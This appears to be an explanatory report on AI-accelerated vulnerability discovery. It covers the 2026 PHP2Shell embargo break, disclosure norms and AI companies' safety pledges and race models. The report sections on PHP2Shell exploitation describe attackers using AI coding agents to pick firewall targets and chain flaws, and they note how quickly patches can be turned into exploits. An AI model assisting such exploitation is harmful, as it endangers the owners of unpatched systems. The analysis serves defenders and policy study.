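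The compromise is close to what ROI AI had conceded on oss-security, that working on a change in public is reasonable as long as the sensitive details stay out of it. It also improves the patches because, as Rudra explains, fixes on the public lists go through automated tests and review that privately written fixes skip. The weakness is that the fix itself reveals the flaw to anyone who can do what Anand did with React. Copy Fail's fix had been public for four weeks when the attacks came. The policy therefore depends on distributions and their users installing fixes quickly. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI is finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), but an attacker with a model may need less than a day.

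The rule is itself a voluntary norm. Nobody can tell for certain whether a reporter used AI, and a reporter who prefers an embargo can avoid mentioning AI. The maintainers' main sanction is to ignore reports, which hurts them too if the flaw is real.

Even experienced organisations make mistakes under this load. In October Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, apparently posted several unpatched kernel flaws to a public mailing list by mistake. Two of them scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Word of two critical PHP flaws also leaked early that month, as TechTarget reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

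### More flaws than anyone can fix

Software makers and researchers worldwide had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI and found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, about the same share as before. The Linux kernel alone is approaching 2,000 recorded flaws per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

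The steady share is reassuring in one respect, because it means that attackers are not using most of what AI tools find. But the number of flaws they use has roughly doubled, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and the same share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. The share could also stay flat while attackers exploit more of the serious flaws, if AI tools mostly add minor ones that no attacker would bother with. It counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and it can't settle the argument on oss-security because it doesn't show how soon those attacks began or whether the flaw was under embargo at the time.

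Maintainers fix flaws much more slowly than AI tools find them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found, many of them through Glasswing, a programme built around a model that it does not offer to everyone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's review was critical, and its counts mean that about 4% of the flaws were marked as fixed. Some of the reports may be recent, and the ledger may lag behind repairs.

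A backlog like this undermines the 90-day deadline, because the threat of publication can push a reluctant vendor to fix a flaw but can't give volunteers more time. If volunteers can't patch the flaws before the deadline, the finder must either publish them unpatched or let the deadline slip, in which case less overworked vendors will learn that it is negotiable. In an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway calls for governments and companies to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair. On a smaller scale, finders can help by sending a tested fix with each report, as the kernel project asks them to.

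### Rewards, legal protection and a duty to report

Bug bounties, which vendors pay for private reports of flaws, give finders a reason not to sell to criminals. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) studied the programmes for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find flaws to exploit. By its reasoning, a report is worth more when an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the vendor's own staff. Widespread AI tools should therefore make real reports more valuable. But they also let people produce worthless ones with almost no effort, and bounties encourage people to submit them. Bachmeyer recalls that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to cancel its bounty because of the volume of poor AI-written submissions.

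Many vendors' disclosure policies include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and stay within stated limits. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Safe harbours make it less risky for honest finders to report flaws, but they don't stop an anonymous person from publishing an exploit.

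The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, turned part of the norm into law. It covers most products with software that companies sell in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and deal with flaws without delay. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

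The reporting duty begins only when the manufacturer knows that attackers are using the flaw, so it does not force anyone to reveal an embargoed flaw that isn't known to be under attack. When the duty does apply, more people learn about the flaw before it is patched, though the act lets the authorities withhold the details from others when sharing them would be dangerous. Volunteers who write free software without selling it are largely exempt, so the 90-day deadline remains the main outside pressure to fix flaws in much of the code that AI tools are now searching.

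## The broken embargo on two PHP flaws in October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, close to 100 companies were keeping two serious flaws in it secret until a fix was ready. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One of the companies, Chainguard, published repaired software about six hours before the agreed time.

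### From a 2024 audit to an embargo

The fullest account of the months before the leak is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a statement by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing a problem the audit had found, a developer noticed signs of another in how PHP behaves when a request reaches its memory limit. Someone sketched a possible attack, but nobody could make it work.

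Each of the several fixes the security team drafted had a drawback. One would have broken existing PHP programs, another could have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

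AI tools made the flaw urgent in August 2026. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Under this programme, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July. Twelve days later, it reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026).

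Companies that distribute PHP received the patch in advance. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, said close to 100 companies were under the embargo (Barnes 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

### The last five days

The PHP team planned to release the fix on 22 October. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which supplies ready-built copies of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw itself that night. It used its own tooling and a frontier AI model (one of the most capable available), with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. On Saturday, Chainguard received the full details, confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report, and helped test the fixes.

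The embargo began to break at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers started circulating on forums and social media with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10 out of 10. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the real score was 9.2 and that no technical details had leaked at that point. One forum user later apologised, explaining that they had wanted to alert people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle and hadn't known about any embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* adds that several users were leaking the news.

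The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It didn't release the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Around 20:00 UTC on 20 October, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread.

Chainguard published its fixed builds at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, six hours and 19 minutes before the new release time.

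### Why the rediscovery matters more than the leak

More careful insiders could have prevented the leak and the video, but they could not have stopped Chainguard from finding the flaw, because on the night of 16 October Chainguard did not have the details and did not need them. An attacker with a similar model could have done the same search and would have had no reason to tell the PHP team or keep to its schedule.

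Chainguard, however, knew which program to search and that there was something to find. An attacker without that hint would have had to divide the same effort among many programs. But the leak on 20 October gave everyone the hint almost two days before the planned release, so if one night was enough for Chainguard, the leaked catalogue numbers were dangerous even without technical details.

Lorenc also had a commercial reason to stress how easy the search was. Two days before the rediscovery, Chainguard (2026) had launched a product that uses frontier models to find flaws and write fixes. The basic prompt ran inside the company's own tooling, so a beginner with a chatbot might not have got the same result. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and in its statement the foundation doesn't credit that scan with finding the attack.

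The August reports don't depend on Lorenc's word. PHP's developers had known about the memory problem since 2024 without finding a practical attack, and then two teams reported its cause on the same day. Those teams were working in or alongside the same audit programme, so their simultaneous reports are weak evidence of how many attackers were looking. Still, Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures involving several parties, because people with AI tools are auditing the same foundational code.

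### Chainguard and the PHP Foundation disagree

Lorenc gave three reasons for releasing early. Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much was already public about the coming fix, and by Tuesday night several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. He said the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow early release once there is such evidence. He decided after a video call with several other researchers, and Chainguard released the builds to everyone, including non-customers.

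Adermann, who wrote the PHP Foundation's statement, replied that the vendors had reported only that people were "probing, trying to exploit". He said the group had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as new information arrived, and that Chainguard acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team". Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. These claims could both be true if Lorenc told other vendors but not PHP's developers, but neither man says exactly whom Lorenc told or when.

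The PHP Foundation complained mainly that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Six hours is a long time to study a fix, given that Anand turned React's patches into an exploit in 30 minutes. Barnes, who sides with the PHP Foundation, argues that embargoes would be impossible if probing were enough to end them, because someone is always probing.

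Even without confirmed attacks, Lorenc had good reason to suspect that attackers already knew about the flaw if his company could find it in a night. But that is a reason for everyone to release sooner. When only one distributor releases, its own users get the fix a few hours earlier, but attackers can examine it while most other people can't easily switch to that distributor's builds.

### What attackers had done by then

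On 22 October, the day after the release, Amazon provided the earliest evidence of an attack. One of the decoy servers it runs to record attacks had logged an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October. The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service, so Amazon thought a hostile actor was probably behind it. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon as saying it didn't know how the actor had got the information. Someone under the embargo may have leaked it, or an outsider may have found the flaw independently.

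Other attempts followed the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a request resembling an attack at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about two hours after Calif's video. Amazon recorded more between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC the next morning, apparently from several actors. OffSeq's decoys can only record attempts, and Amazon didn't know whether any it saw would have worked on a real system.

Adermann was therefore right that nobody had confirmed a successful attack before the release, but people were already trying to use the flaws, as Lorenc said. Amazon's later report suggests that these attempts began before the public leak.

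The confirmed cases of successful exploitation came after the fix. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) describes the first convincing evidence, from a researcher at Perplexity. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) covers findings by the security firms Dream and GreyNoise.

| When it happened | Who reported it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon | An attempt on a decoy server, with unclear chances against a real one |
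| 20–21 October, before the fix | OffSeq and Amazon | More attempts on decoy servers, none confirmed as successful |
| Mostly 23–24 October | Dream | 24 compromised firewalls |
| By 24 October | Adel Karimi of Perplexity | Attackers running their own code on decoy servers |
| By 29 October | GreyNoise | At least six successful attacks |

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. Unit 42, the research division of Palo Alto Networks, had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim on 25 October because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

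The attacker in Dream's case comes closest to the outsider whom an embargo can't bind. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor and found traces of Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and used an exploit that Dream thinks they developed independently for that product. PHP2Shell alone didn't give full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux. They went further on only two of the 24 firewalls, both apparently in an environment affiliated with the US government.

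Dream didn't name the firewall's maker. Palo Alto Networks separately reported attacks on its firewalls where owners had left the management pages open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

### The unilateralist's curse

Chainguard's decision resembles a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning parties can each take an action, and each takes it if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Because any one of them can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the action. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will act when nobody should.

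Suppose that an early release would really do harm, with a net value of −10 on some scale. Each of 100 vendors estimates that value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5, and releases early if its estimate is above zero. A vendor has to err by two standard deviations to do so, which has a probability *q* of about 0.023. With *N* vendors,

chance that at least one releases early = 1 − (1 − q)^N

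The chance that at least one vendor breaks the embargo is 11% with five vendors and 90% with 100. With 100 vendors, the average estimate is still close to −10, but the highest is typically about +2.5. The arithmetic is the same as for a secret that 100 parties share, except that here the vendor that breaks the embargo means well.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The parties can pool their information before anyone acts, or agree to follow a group decision. If they can't do either, each can allow for the chance that it is acting only because its own estimate is unusually high. In the example, vendors that wait for an estimate above 5.4 instead of zero cut the chance of a mistaken release from 90% to 10%. The higher threshold would rarely block an early release that was really worth +10, because at least one of the 100 vendors would almost certainly still get an estimate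 above 5.4.

The PHP case fits the structure well. Each company that had the patch could publish it, and nobody could undo that. Chainguard had also just found the flaw in one night, so it may have thought the secret would get out sooner than the others expected, and therefore viewed early release more favorably.

But these vendors were not judging independently, because they shared a Slack channel and saw many of the same reports. If their errors had been perfectly correlated, the chance in the example would have stayed at 2.3% however many vendors there were. According to Adermann, the group also kept reviewing the embargo, so it already had a way to pool information. If Chainguard made a mistake, it was to overrule that process.

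The model also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, but Chainguard sells fixed software and could gain from having it first. The curse explains only cases where acting was a mistake. Nobody has publicly tied an attack to Chainguard's early builds or shown that the builds stopped one, so the actual value of those six hours is unknown.

The curse doesn't explain the other breaches. The forum user didn't know about the embargo, and Calif published its video by accident. An attacker who finds the flaw isn't trying to do good, so asking for restraint would not help.

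PHP's security team had the opposite problem in 2024. When a group needs consensus, one doubtful member can delay a decision, so the group tends to follow its most cautious member. The team's move to majority decisions addresses that problem. Voting could also protect the vendors from the curse, but only if they all accepted the result.

### Precautions and actual damage

Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and many did so before the patches came out. Japanese banks went offline too. By the next day Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

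By 30 October attackers had taken full control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls but hadn't compromised any site running WordPress, a widely used website system built on PHP (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). *I want my Wednesday back*, by the developer Luitjes (2026), explains that attackers had trouble because the exploit depended on the exact version of the software and on conditions that ordinary traffic disrupts. A firewall is an easier target because many customers run identical copies, so an attacker can tailor an exploit once and reuse it.

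Quick patching alone can't explain why so few websites were compromised. A VirusTotal analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the PHP project no longer updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. With so many targets left, an easy attack would probably have produced far more victims.

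The rush to patch was still reasonable. Calif had shown that an attack could work against PHP's default settings in one common type of installation, and defenders couldn't yet know how hard it would be elsewhere. Wiz later said that partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets. In hindsight, taking a website offline looks excessive for ordinary sites, but less so for a bank, which has more to lose from a break-in. The half-broken embargo made the decision harder, because site owners had heard of a flaw with the maximum severity score but had no details to help them judge their own risk. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

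Despite its problems, the embargo gave developers 71 days from Calif's report to write a difficult fix. The first confirmed successes in exploiting the flaws came after that fix was available, whereas no Linux distribution had a patch ready when Dirty Frag became public. The web host DreamHost had updated its entire network by 22 October. Makers of products that contain PHP took longer, and Cisco was still investigating some of its products on 26 October.

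### What happens to a company that breaks an embargo

Reports by Greig and Barnes from the first two days mention no penalty for Chainguard beyond public criticism. Fear of being identified couldn't have deterred Chainguard, because the builds carried its name and Lorenc defended the decision openly. An established company can risk its reputation this way if it expects customers to approve.

The PHP team could leave Chainguard out of future embargoes. Chainguard would then lose advance patches, which matter to its business, but it would also be free of any promise to keep quiet about flaws it finds on its own. Lorenc says his company works through hundreds of disclosures a day, so PHP's developers might prefer to keep including it.

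Less than a month later, other companies published details of a different serious flaw about six hours before the embargo ended, when its vendor had not yet released a patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research*, Space Rogue (2026), whose employer had kept to the embargo, blamed marketing departments chasing attention and warned that "people absolutely remember who can't be trusted".

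## How far companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House

It is hard to tell whether AI companies have broken the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. Most of those promises concern work inside the company, and the White House set up no way of checking that work, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish. Chainguard's breach of the PHP embargo was much easier to see, because Chainguard put its name on the builds and everyone could tell what it had done and when.

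Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each company promised to:

1. have its own staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangers (red-teaming), including help with biological weapons or hacking
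2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect the weights of its unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fall short and how it tested them
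7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI against major problems such as climate change and cancer

The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

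### Promises precise enough to break

A few promises in the three-page document were specific enough for a company to break. Signatories promised to include AI systems in any bug bounty they already ran, to give significant attention to whether a model could copy itself, and to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it. Other promises were so loose that a company could hardly break them. Signatories would "commit generally" to goals such as protecting children and advancing privacy, with no indication of how much would be enough.

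A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the promise was worded so vaguely that even a bounty with large gaps arguably complied.

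### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

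The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no by coin flip would agree on about 50%. It was often unclear what counted as keeping a promise, even after the team had turned the promises into yes-or-no questions.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). The other ten companies ranged from IBM at 53% to Apple at 13%. The average was 53.3%, though it appears as 54% in the published abstract and as 52% or 53% in other versions. It is the average share of indicators for which a company had published enough evidence, not the share of companies that kept their promises.

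The average is also slightly inflated. Companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and automatically received full credit. Without that credit, the overall average falls to 50%.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights. The published abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but the same paper's results section gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the longer version's table of scores and zero in the text.

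Some of these zeros matter less than others. Meta and Stability AI released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so they had less to keep secret. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them.

One of Anthropic's scores shows how strict the method could be. The White House text called for limiting access to weights to "those whose job function requires it". Anthropic's safety policy described tools for managing access, and the company said it was introducing two-person controls specifically to protect its weights. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a point for cybersecurity but a zero for limiting access, because the policy didn't state that the limits applied to the weights. It would be surprising if every Anthropic employee could copy the weights, but the company hadn't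 said in writing that they couldn't.

The method could also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had over 15 months, so the extra time probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

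Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, may matter more than when a company signed. The forum's six members at the time all signed in July and averaged 74.4%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, because the forum lets members share information about risks, but that would explain less than 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and the other ten companies.

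The forum's members are also mostly very large companies with staff to write safety reports. If the first companies to sign were already doing most of what the White House wanted, their high scores are weak evidence that signing had an effect. The Responsible Care studies had the reverse problem, because companies with dirtier plants had joined.

### Published evidence and actual conduct

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven in secret would score zero on them. It might have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed description of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

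A high score can be just as misleading. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. The scores could not reflect this because Wang and colleagues excluded news reports and checked only whether the company had documented its tests, not how well it had run them.

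The sixth commitment is therefore the fairest test, because a company that owed a report and didn't publish it broke its promise. Companies scored an average of 64% on it, but scores varied greatly with the kind of information. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would probably have done without any promise because it helps to sell the models. All but Apple listed uses they did not allow. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the standard. Some of the other 11 may not have owed a report, because the commitments applied only to more powerful models.

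Outsiders still can't check some of the promises. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Compared with no promise at all

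Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that didn't sign, so they couldn't tell what the promises changed. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so some of the conduct they credited may predate the promises.

FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that many of the commitments covered work the companies were likely to do anyway. It also cites progress updates published by Google and Salesforce as some evidence that the pledge made companies more open. Anthropic went further, with a page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. This was new, because the institute did not exist when they signed the pledge, but they might have agreed to it anyway.

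In late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI and Amazon did not answer the question but said they looked forward to working with the government. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' promises.

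### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would evaluate its models for severe risks and manage those risks. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

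A month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original 16. xAI had published only a draft. The total does not seem to have risen since. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had the same 12 companies in December 2025. Of the other eight, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR lists separately. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

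The companies had promised more than to publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded shortly after the deadline that most signatories had not fully met the commitment, including Meta and xAI, although both are on METR's list.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would score 51%, so most could do much better without inventing anything.

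Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" in their frameworks when describing major steps like pausing development. An outsider then can't tell whether a company has kept its word, because it never said what it would do. This vagueness could also weaken a newer California law that lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

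### A scorecard from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action against extreme risks from AI, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each one. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows the results alongside the two rounds of promises.

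| Company | Signed White House commitments | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D- (0.87) |
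| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

The four companies that signed the White House commitments have an average grade of 2.07, and the other five average 0.64. Wang and colleagues lacked this comparison between signatories and non-signatories, but it doesn't show that signing made companies safer. Four of the five non-signatories are Chinese or European, and the White House dealt mainly with American companies. The fifth, xAI, is the closest comparison because it is American and builds frontier models, and it received a failing grade. But one company is weak evidence, and xAI's grade may have more to do with its leadership than with not having signed.

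Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is an even weaker guide to its grade. Alibaba Cloud did not sign but scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did. xAI has also published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that nothing in xAI's procedures connects a model's dangerous test results to the decision whether to release it.

Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies mostly on public documents and can't verify what companies report. It also surveyed the companies, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and another is whether a company has endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute supports. A company can therefore lose credit for not cooperating with the institute, although the experts were free to ignore both indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety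 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. That may have made them grade more harshly, but it doesn't obviously explain how the companies ranked.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

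### Who did not sign

Two of the nine leading developers in the index (22%), DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed neither set of promises. The White House commitments do not cover five of the nine (56%), and four (44%) have not published a framework, whether or not they promised one. These shares depend on which companies the institute chose. It started from a ranking of the most capable models, but also ensured that North America, Europe and Asia were represented, and it kept DeepSeek although DeepSeek's models had dropped out of the top ten at the time. The shares also count each company once, regardless of how many people use its models.

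DeepSeek and Alibaba still have to follow Chinese law, which requires companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to remove unlawful content, correct their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute attributes Alibaba's rating largely to this regulation rather than to the company's own safety work. But it notes that the reporting rules mainly concern unlawful content and are not directly tied to the catastrophic risks that the Seoul frameworks address.

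## Safety pledges when competitors do not make them

Companies that made safety promises compete with others, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, that did not. A company that delays a model to make it safer loses sales and may fall behind, while everyone shares the benefit, including rivals that took no care. Suppose a three-month delay costs a company $1 billion and lowers the expected damage to the world by $20 billion. If the company and its owners would bear 1% of that damage, the delay saves them only $200 million, so they have a financial reason to release the model early. If customers use a rival's equally dangerous model during those three months, the delay lowers the expected damage by less than $20 billion.

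### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a game, which they published as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team i has a capability cᵢ, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so

scoreᵢ = cᵢ − sᵢ

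The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so in this model it hurts them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

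Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win and expect (1 − e)s. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, win the race and expect about s − Δ. It will stay behind only if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means that s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ ≥ e

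With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full care, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Adding teams raises the risk because it is likely to shrink the lead.

Now suppose that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning, but it makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n when there are n teams. These effects balance at s = μ/(n·e), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the model's assumptions give these chances of disaster:

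| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

*Racing to the precipice* describes it as surprising, in its abstract, that information can increase the danger. Two teams with no information both take full care, but a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. The danger falls as skill matters more relative to risk-taking, which the model represents with μ. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%, and halving their enmity has the same effect.

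The model leaves out much of what could restrain a real company. Each team moves once, so it has no reputation to protect and no chance to respond to a rival's conduct. The winner takes everything, and safety always slows a team down, although in practice a safer product may attract customers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and developers who skip precautions save money and move faster. But the risk in that model falls only on the careless developer, an assumption that fits an accident that ruins one company's product better than a catastrophe that harms everyone.

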